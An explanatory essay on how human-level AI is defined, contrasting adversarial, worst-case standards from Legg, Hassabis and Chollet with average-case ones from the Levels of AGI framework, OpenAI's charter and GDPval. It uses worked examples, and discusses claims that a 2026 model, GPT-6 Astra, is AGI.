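# Worst-case and average-case definitions of human-level AI

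## What has to be settled before an AI counts as human-level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The term dates from the early 2000s, when, according to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, people used it to distinguish such a system from the "narrow" programs of the day, which each did one job, such as filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. There is still no agreement on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. One camp holds that an AI is human-level only when people who search hard can no longer find a task that humans can do and it can't. Another holds that it is human-level once it does as well as people on most tasks, or on average over some stated range of tasks. Current systems outperform specialists at some work but fail at some things most people find simple, so the two camps can reach opposite conclusions about the same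 system.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also told reporters "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Brockman was using OpenAI's own phrase for AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", while Huang gave no definition (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

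In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI by that measure already existed (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post left out the billion-dollar company. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He may have had one, but that would not make his claim false. The larger problem is that nobody can check the September claim, because Huang gave no test for it.

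*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman, asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that people have their own definitions and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting people's opinions, and the prediction could come true even if each of them had a different threshold in mind.

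ARC Prize, the foundation behind the most quoted piece of evidence, was more cautious. It builds puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and had measured Astra at 99.9% on its latest set in one of two test set-ups. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called the result a major milestone but declined to say that Astra was AGI, and repeated its earlier warning that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Much of life lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of these puzzles.

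A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to making coffee, earning a degree and holding down a job. The paper found that none of the tests is generally accepted. It also noted that when a company announces several results at once, it is easy to mistake what several systems can do together for evidence about one of them. At about the same time, OpenAI had disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

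### Four choices inside one word

A definition of human-level AI has to settle which tasks count, which people the AI is compared with, how the scores combine into one verdict, and how hard testers try to make the AI fail or succeed. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised most of these questions when Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, asked her about OpenAI's definition. "Which humans? Smarter at what?" she said. She also asked under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

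A definition of human-level AI has to specify which tasks count, because an AI's performance can vary widely between them. The results that the AGI Society collected for Astra include 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. These percentages are shares of each test, so the 41.4% does not by itself put Astra below people, who might score lower. OpenAI's charter limits the tasks to "economically valuable work". Johnson objects that this builds in a value judgement, because economic value depends on wages and institutions and leaves out much of care and ethical judgement.

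*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes three starting points for the list: human cognitive abilities, which psychologists sort into ten to twenty broad categories; practical skills; and the tasks for which people actually use AI. A list of skills can grow too long to manage. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A list based on actual use changes as the economy does. None of the three is obviously right, and an AI could reach human level on one list years before another.

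Which people an AI should be compared with is just as unsettled. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". A widely cited definition that Roytburg quotes sets the bar at a "well-educated adult". Yet she offers as a concrete version of that bar a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, which includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, something very few well-educated adults could do. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a still higher bar from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In his thought experiment, an AI that knows only what people knew in 1910 has to come up with general relativity. Testers compare an AI with a human baseline, which is the measured performance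 of the general public, experts or some part of either group. ARC Prize used the median number of moves among members of the public who finished a level, which excluded the people who gave up.

Someone must also decide how to turn many scores into a yes or a no. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, however badly the system did on the other two. According to Bauschard, Hassabis wants consistency as well as breadth, so excelling at some tasks would not make up for failing badly at others.

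The choice people most often leave unstated is how much effort testers should make, which can make a model look more or less capable. Testers can work to bring out the most a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software around the model that handles its memory, tools and prompts. Astra's best score on the ARC puzzles was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Testers can also look for tasks that the model fails, or build them, which is adversarial task search. Walsh's bet is on how such a search would end. Whether a model succeeds can also depend on how much human supervision the test allows. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists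 to Spotify. It finished the job, but he sat "babysitting it for three hours".

### Mean, minimum and maximum

Once the tasks, the people and the effort are fixed, the AI's performance on each task can be scored against a human baseline of 100, so that 200 means twice as good as people and 50 means half as good. Real tests seldom give such tidy ratios, but the logic does not depend on them. The mean is the AI's average score across all the tasks. The minimum, or floor, is the score on its weakest task, and the maximum, or ceiling, is the score on its strongest. An AI that scores far above 100 on some tasks and far below it on others has a jagged profile.

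Both camps' views can now stand as claims:

- The adversarial, or worst-case, standard: for every task that people can do, the AI does it at least as well. Its minimum is 100 or more.
- The typical-performance, or average-case, standard: over a stated spread of tasks, the AI does as well as people. Its mean is 100 or more, or, in a version that counts tasks, it reaches 100 on most of them.

The terms "worst-case" and "average-case" come from the analysis of algorithms, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a procedure needs. In that field, the worst case is the largest number of steps that any input of a given size requires, and the average case is the expected number of steps over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

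The adversarial and typical-performance claims need different kinds of evidence. A single task that people do and the AI fails refutes the adversarial claim, but no finite run of successes can prove it, because nobody has a complete list of the things people can do. The typical-performance claim is about the AI's mean performance, so a single failure doesn't refute it. Testers can estimate that mean from a fair sample of tasks, but only after somebody has specified the distribution of tasks, and critics who dislike the result can always dispute that choice.

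### Two systems, five tasks

The standards can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical System A might be slightly better than people at everything, while System B is much better at most things and very bad at one.

| | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 | 105 | 180 |
| Task 2 | 100 | 105 | 160 |
| Task 3 | 100 | 105 | 150 |
| Task 4 | 100 | 105 | 120 |
| Task 5 | 100 | 105 | 20 |
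| Mean | 100 | 105 | 126 |
| Minimum (floor) | 100 | 105 | 20 |
| Maximum (ceiling) | 100 | 105 | 180 |

System A passes both standards. System B has the higher mean and beats people on four of the five tasks, so it easily passes the typical-performance standard, but it fails the adversarial standard because of task 5. The two standards also rank the systems in opposite orders, because A has the higher minimum. For a fixed list of tasks, the minimum can't exceed the mean, so any system that passes the adversarial standard also passes the typical-performance standard. The reverse is not true, since B passes only the typical-performance standard.

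None of these verdicts is very robust. Dropping task 5 would raise B's lowest score to 120, so B would pass both standards. Keeping task 5 but giving it 40% of the weight, with the other four tasks sharing the rest equally, would lower B's mean to 99.5, so B would fail both. Raising the human baseline by a tenth, perhaps by recruiting slightly better people, would make A fall short on every task but leave B's verdicts unchanged. If a better harness raised B's score on task 5 from 20 to 100, B would pass both standards without any change to the underlying model.

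When an adversarial search adds a task to the list, the minimum score can fall but not rise, the maximum can rise but not fall, and the mean can move either way. The minimum found after a short search is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and the maximum found is a lower bound on the true maximum. So a claim that an AI has no weakness below human level means little without an account of how hard people looked for one.

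A real model can show the same pattern as B, at least on a pair of tasks. Morris and colleagues measure a model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's scores vary. They cap each distance, for instance at three, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average for human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on an early set of ARC puzzles. Its mean over the two was 0.49, so on these tasks it would pass an average-case standard but fail a worst-case one. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 and would pass both. Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, and the paper uses them only to illustrate the method.

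The same paper proposes a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two Gemini models, mostly because the weaker skill caught up. The index measures how uneven the scores are, not how high they are. System A would get zero, and so would a system that scored 50 on all five tasks. People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with groups of people and call it jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. Toner argues that if AI had improved evenly, the rival definitions of AGI might all have been met at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. With uneven progress, they can be met at widely separated times.

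If B's two best scores were both 170 instead of 180 and 160, its ceiling would drop from 180 to 170, but its mean and floor would stay the same. B would be rated the same under both standards, though the difference could matter a good deal if task 1 were something like breaking into computer networks. Astra had a high ceiling of this sort. According to Fried, it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, a decision that did not depend on Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old. This was in August, weeks before Brockman spoke of an AGI era.

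## The adversarial standard: no task left on which people do better

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, stated the adversarial standard in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), writing that AGI will have arrived once it is "simply impossible" to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 model had just set a record on the puzzles, but Chollet didn't think it was AGI because it still failed at some very easy tasks.

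Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, gave a similar definition in July 2025. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* he said that AGI will exist when people can "no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot", and not before. He called this an observational definition and set it beside another, on which an AI is AGI if it learns as efficiently as a person. An AI might meet the first definition but not the second. If it had practised almost everything people do, searchers might find no problem that only people could solve, yet it might need far more practice than a person to learn a new card game. Searchers could count this slow learning as a failure by setting the card game as a task and allowing only a few rounds of practice. ARC Prize now includes efficiency in its main definition. In September 2026 it described AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human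 can, as efficiently as a human can.

Demis Hassabis said how long people should keep looking, which neither Chollet nor Kamradt did. In an on-stage interview at Google's developer conference on 20 May 2025, he said that one person could find an obvious flaw in any chatbot of the time within minutes, such as a school maths problem it couldn't solve or a simple game it couldn't play. Before he would call a system AGI, it should take a team of experts a couple of months to find "an obvious hole" in it. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported the interview, and The Singju Post transcribed it.

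Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped to popularise the term AGI, has the most detailed version of this standard. In October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how anyone would know that human-level AI had arrived. Legg wanted a broad suite of tests, followed by a deliberate attempt to find things that people can clearly do and the machine can't. He described the procedure in more detail on 11 December 2025 in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry. There he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

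Legg's test for minimal AGI would begin with perhaps thousands of tasks on which the testers know how well people typically do. An AI that falls short on any of them is not minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people gets "a month or two" to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. They may look inside the system and do whatever else they like. If they find such a task, the AI fails by definition. If they have found none after a few months, Legg would say that, for most practical purposes, the AI has reached minimal AGI.

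The battery is easy to repeat and should catch the common failures, so the team can use its months to look for rare ones. In 2025, Legg thought there was still a long tail of rare failures. His examples were failures at learning new skills over time in a job, at judging which of two cars in a picture is really larger when one is further away, and at counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram.

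### The adversarial Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, how easily a machine can pass for a person depends on the judge. A casual judge might chat about the weather, while one who knows how AI systems fail will test for those failures. An adversarial Turing test uses judges with that knowledge and gives them time to apply it.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus describes a strict adversarial test. The conversation lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human competitors have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges do their best to unmask the AI, while the human competitors do their best to show that they are human. The pass mark is lenient by comparison, since the AI needs only half the judges to rate it more human than a fifth of the human competitors. With five competitors, the AI could rank fifth out of six with half the judges and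 last with the others, and still pass.

A Turing test is a flawed way to define human-level AI because judges look for signs of a machine, and some of those signs are strengths. An AI that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal itself by outperforming people. It has to hide such abilities to pass, which has little to do with whether it lacks any human ability. A two-hour conversation also can't test anything that takes a person a week to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that Turing tests rely on "unreliable human judges" who have no clear definition of what they are judging. He added that Turing meant the game largely as a device in a philosophical argument, not as a literal test.

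The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, in which the AI has to do useful work instead of passing for a person. The judge can still design any experience, without revealing it to the AI in advance. This is much closer to what Legg has in mind, though Legg's searchers look for any cognitive task, not only useful ones.

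### The case for looking for failures

The main argument for searching for tasks on which people do better is that developers can train for any test they know about. Chollet argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task without making it better at anything else. One of his examples is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Thomas Evans worked out how to solve such puzzles and wrote the method into the program, so its success mostly reflected his own intelligence. Adding other kinds of puzzles would not have changed much, because a developer can also prepare for a long list of known tasks.

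This can happen without anyone cheating. Ng notes that AI teams tune their models to published tests at least indirectly, because they watch the scores. Marcus complained in 2023 that outsiders who don't know what was in a model's training data can't tell whether it worked out an answer or had more or less seen it before. A task invented after the model is finished avoids most of these problems, but not all, since it may turn out to be an old task in a different form.

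Chollet also has a deeper reason, based on what generality means. He distinguishes the ability to handle situations that are new to the system from the ability to handle those that are also new to its developer, which he calls "developer-aware generalization". Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that would serve for other things. A chess program may be able to do nothing else, because its programmers did the learning. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of acquiring new skills over a broad range.

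If he is right, a high score on a list of known tasks may reflect the work of the people who prepared for the list more than the ability of the AI. The AI's generality would show only in situations those people had not planned for, and outside searchers are a good source of those. Chollet suggested automating part of this search with a "teacher" program that would keep inventing tasks that were new and difficult for a given AI but still solvable. The program would draw on the real world so that it did not run out of novelty.

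A search can also produce unusually clear evidence. Kamradt stressed this in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a 2026 interview given soon after the third set of ARC puzzles came out. He said that ARC Prize makes "a falsifiable claim": people can do these problems, AI can't, and therefore AGI has not arrived. Critics can dispute an average by questioning the choice of tasks, but to dispute a counterexample they must show either that people can't do the task or that the AI can, and both can be checked by trying.

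The most intuitively appealing argument is that people don't fail at the basics of what they know. If a mathematics professor couldn't count the spokes of a wheel, we would be astonished and start to wonder how she had produced her theorems. René Descartes reasoned the same way about machines in 1637, in a passage Chollet uses as an epigraph. Descartes wrote that however well machines did some things, they "would inevitably fail in others", and that these failures would show that they were not acting through understanding. Chollet similarly read o3's failures at very easy tasks as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence.

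I find this the weakest of the four arguments, at least as an argument about general ability. People fail at simple things too, such as seeing through an optical illusion. Legg allows for that by counting only failures that would surprise us in a person. But our sense of surprise comes from experience with people, who learn the easy parts of a subject before the hard ones. Chollet's own chess example shows that inferences about people don't carry over to machines that became competent in some other way. We therefore can't infer general ability from brilliance at chess, or a lack of it from a blunder at counting. The blunder does prove that the machine can't count reliably, which is enough for it to fail the adversarial standard.

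### What an empty search proves

The claim that no task exists which people can do and the AI can't is easily confused with the claim that people have looked for such a task and not found one. Only the claim about the search can ever be proved, and a few hours of careless searching could be enough to make it true.

Chollet speaks of the search becoming "impossible", which sounds like a claim that no task is left on which people do better, while Kamradt's "no longer come up with" is about whether people can find one. Legg addressed this difference in his interview with Patel. He granted that there might be something people can do and the machine can't, which nobody had found. But if people can't find it "with some effort", he said, "then for all practical purposes, you have an AGI".

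If testers find no task at which an AI fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how they chose the tasks. It is easiest to calculate when they chose at random. If the AI fails at a share *p* of all the tasks people can do, and testers draw *n* of those tasks at random, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *n* = 3,000, that is about 5%. So after 3,000 passes and no failures, the testers can be fairly confident that the AI fails at fewer than one task in 1,000. If people can do a million tasks, the AI could still fail at hundreds of them.

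Good searchers should do much better than random draws, because they look where they expect trouble. But the formula no longer applies to them, and nobody can say what share of the remaining failures a clever team would have found in two months. One remedy would be to give the team a model with a few weaknesses known only to the organiser and see how many it finds. If it missed most of them, there would be little reason to trust its assurance that another model had none. Neither Legg nor Hassabis mentions such a check, and I think their tests need one.

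The adversarial standard is therefore much better for showing that an AI is not AGI than for showing that it is. Lukas Donkers, a game developer at ARC Prize, told Push to Talk that people could be very confident there was no AGI while the new puzzles remained unsolved, but that solving them would not mean AGI had arrived. So ARC Prize was consistent when it declined to call Astra AGI in September, but a sceptic could give the same answer after every future set of puzzles. The standard can be met only if somebody specifies in advance who will search for tasks that people do better, how long they will search, what access to the AI they will have, and which tasks count.

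### How Legg and Hassabis limit the search

| | Searchers | Time | Access | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet and Kamradt | Anyone | No limit | Not stated | A task that people can do and the AI can't |
| Hassabis | A team of experts | About two months | Not stated | An "obvious hole" |
| Legg | A team of people | A month or two, perhaps a few | Full, including the AI's inner workings | A cognitive task that people can typically do |
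| Adversarial Turing test | Judges who are experts on AI | At least two hours | Conversation | Anything that reveals a machine |

Hassabis and Legg both speak of a team and a couple of months, but they use the time differently. Legg's test is pass or fail, so if the team finds in its sixth week that an AI can't follow the rules of a children's card game, the AI has failed. Hassabis measures how long it takes to find such a flaw. An AI that took experts six weeks to find a flaw in has come close to the consistency he wants, and an AI can improve on his scale from minutes to days to months.

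The gap Hassabis had in mind is large. Suppose that one person needed ten minutes to find a flaw in a 2025 AI, and that five experts would need 40 eight-hour days to find one in a future AI. The effort would have risen to 1,600 person-hours, nearly 10,000 times as much.

Legg gives the searchers more access, letting them see the model's internal workings. People with that access can sometimes calculate which inputs will make the model fail, while outsiders have to guess. But the companies with the leading models don't publish those workings, so only the developer, or a team it invites, could run Legg's test in full. Showing that a model is AGI therefore requires the developer's help, though an outsider with an ordinary subscription can prove that it is not. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged during the search. If it repaired each failure as the team reported it, the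 team would be testing a different model every week, and a final week without failures would be little evidence that the model is AGI.

Legg and Hassabis, both founders of DeepMind, also disagree about which tasks count. Legg includes only cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In the conference interview, Hassabis said that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and he linked this to robots. He also set a much higher bar for ability. He considered matching a typical person an important milestone that deserved its own name, perhaps "typical human intelligence", but he reserved "AGI" for a system that could do everything the best human brains have done, including those of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. Legg calls roughly that level "full AGI". An AI that survived Legg's search could therefore be minimal AGI under his definition without being AGI under Hassabis's.

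Hassabis in effect has two requirements, extraordinary range and ordinary consistency. A couple of months of searching for obvious holes tests only the consistency. It could not settle whether an AI meets the higher bar of extraordinary range, because failing to match Einstein is hardly an obvious hole when most people fail to match him too.

### Whether Legg moved the goalposts

In 2023 Legg wrote on Twitter that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that it was not far off. Marcus accused him of moving the goalposts, complaining that Legg was now asking only for a machine that beats most untrained people most of the time. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had defined AGI as a flexible, general kind of intelligence that roughly matches or exceeds people's in resourcefulness and reliability. He had asked Legg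 about this definition at the time and recalled no controversy. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, and two of the five feats he listed for the bet were beyond ordinary untrained people.

Marcus replied with a few tasks he doubted the systems of 2023 could do as well as people. They included handling unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film, and learning a game like chess from modest instruction without breaking its rules. Readers quickly added more. This was a small adversarial search, and its speed fits what Hassabis said two years later about finding flaws in minutes.

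But Marcus's summary of Legg was unfair, because "virtually all" tasks is much stricter than "most of the time". "Virtually" left room for exceptions, but in the October interview Legg said he would want to be sure the system "didn't have a gap" and would send people to look for one. By 2025 an AI that failed a single task in his battery did not meet his definition, so his requirement for how many tasks an AI must master had, if anything, become stricter. Legg also has some historical support for his definition. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that the earliest known use of the term AGI, in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, tied it to the cognitive work that people do in industry and elsewhere.

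Marcus has a stronger case about how well the AI must do each task. He wrote that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He expects an AGI to do what it is asked, and to decline when it can't. If typical people got a long multiplication right four times out of five, an AI with the same record would satisfy Legg on that task but be useless as a calculator. Legg could reply that he is trying to mark the moment when machines join the same broad category of intelligence as people, and that people would be useless as calculators too. The AI's record would also meet Marcus's own definition, which requires reliability "comparable to" that of human intelligence.

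## The typical-performance standard: as good as people at most tasks

An AI fails Legg's test for minimal AGI if it is missing one ability, but such a gap hardly matters under the definition of intelligence he helped write 18 years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the common features of experts' informal definitions into a formula. In words, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will work that out and change its guess.

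The formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
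- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones because they wanted to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

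Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.2 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.25. A specialist that earned nothing in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third would score about 0.03. Dividing both scores by the total weight, 13/32, gives ordinary weighted averages of 0.62 and 0.08 and doesn't change the agents' ranking. The weights of the full infinite set of environments also have a finite total, so universal intelligence is an average in the same sense.

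IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a specialist of this kind. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because the crude program can learn a little in almost any environment. Failures in complicated environments have little effect on the score. An agent that gets nothing in a 20-bit environment loses at most about a millionth of a point. A team of searchers could find hundreds of such failures, and together they would not noticeably change the agent's score.

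The formula contains no human baseline. Nobody can calculate an AI's score or a person's to compare them, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left practical tests, which could only sample the environments, for later. They also wondered whether people would score very well, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. An AI might therefore outscore people on this measure without being able to do much of what they do.

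Researchers still use the idea. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, taken over all computable tasks "or another very broad set of tasks". Any real test has to use a different set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

### Levels of AGI

Legg and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind later tried a more practical approach. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades an AI by depth (how well it does a task compared with people) and breadth (how many tasks it does that well). A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.

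| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare an AI's English prose only with that of literate, fluent adults. In September 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other tasks less well. The paper described level 2, "Competent AGI", as the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI.

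Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent without performing consistently across all tasks. Elsewhere they write that a system is general enough for practical purposes if it passes "the majority" of a benchmark, including tasks the testers add later. They argue that any failures nobody has found by then will be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". This argument works only if the share is very high, because a majority could be 51%, and nobody would call failures on the other 49% of tasks atypical.

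If the required share of tasks is as high as 98%, this standard is close to the adversarial one. According to the paper, testers can show that an AI is below a level by finding tasks that people typically do and it can't do adequately, but they would have to find enough of them. In 2025 Legg asked for only one, so his test is stricter than the framework he co-wrote two years earlier.

The depth requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. A good accountant may reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults at bookkeeping and at writing English, but not at translating Korean, programming or reading X-rays. If the list includes professional skills like these, almost no one would count as "competent" at most of it. The paper left others to draw up the list. A later framework from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), makes a start by setting out the aspects of human cognition that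 an AGI should be able to match.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that are "highly autonomous" and do better than people at most "economically valuable work". This is stricter than the general idea because the AI has to do better than people, while many other definitions only require it to match them, and because it has to work largely by itself. Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI's definition was closest to their level 4, the 99th percentile.

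They liked its focus on what a system can do, but objected, much as Rebecca Johnson did, that economic value may not fully capture artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. They also objected that an AI produces economic value only when somebody uses it. A brilliant AI doctor kept out of hospitals by law would produce no economic value there, though its ability would be the same.

The charter also leaves "most" undefined. It could mean most jobs, most working hours or most of the money people earn, and a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. The definition matters because the charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Without a clear threshold for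 AGI, outsiders can hardly tell whether a rival has that good a chance of reaching it.

The new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are more about the present and less about a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The case for tolerating failures

Defenders of the typical-performance standard point out that no person can do everything people can do. They argue that a standard no person meets can't be the standard for human-level intelligence.

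Legg can answer that he asks only for what people typically do, but even this is demanding when there are many tasks. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, 99% of people can do each one, and results on different tasks are independent. Only about one person in 23,000 would pass them all. In reality, people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so more would pass, but the test could still exclude most of the people it is supposed to represent.

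A firm whose accountant can't read a contract can ask a lawyer, but a thousand copies of one AI all have the same gaps. Somebody who uses "AGI" to mean a replacement for a workforce therefore has good reason to tolerate fewer gaps in an AI than in a person. That reason doesn't apply if "AGI" means a mind about as general as ours, and the objection that a worst-case standard would exclude every person then seems decisive.

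People's habit of excusing their own blind spots is harder to defend. Most of us can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in our heads or recite a page we read this morning, and nobody takes that as evidence against our intelligence. Yet a list of basic abilities based on what machines do well might include both. An AI's failures at counting or judging distances in a picture seem more serious largely because people are good at those things.

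*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that it does, and that "the evidence is clear". The four researchers judge an AI as we judge each other, by accumulating evidence rather than by a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, announcing the article for the University of California San Diego, described three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026 the researchers judged that the leading language models had met the lower two. They argued that general intelligence does not require the third, since few people would meet it.

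A medal shows only how well an AI performs at its best, so its other abilities need to be checked separately. Inferring general ability from a medal works for people because their abilities tend to go together. The expert tier also requires practical reasoning, which strengthens the argument, but only to the extent that there is evidence the AI can do it.

Critics also object to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, whereas nobody fully understands how a human mind works. On its own, this difference doesn't show that there is anything a model can't do, and Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by capabilities rather than inner workings. The objection is more useful as a warning that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine.

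*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the week of the debate, objects more to the question than to the answer. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This criticism is fair, because one can accept that a system is generally intelligent, since it handles many kinds of problem, and still doubt that its abilities are as broad as a person's.

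### GDPval: comparing AI with professionals

An employer may not care about worst-case performance, because an AI's value to a business depends mostly on how it usually performs. The best-known attempt to measure usual performance is OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's GDP. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. People in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

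Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as producing a report, a spreadsheet or a design from a set of files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, and graders made nine per task for each model. They could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed 71% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

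When the paper came out in 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Human level on this measure is slightly above 50%, because ties count as "at least as good". If the AI and the professionals were equally good and tied a tenth of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons, and the AI would be at least as good in 55%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 2025 results are now mainly useful for showing how the test works.

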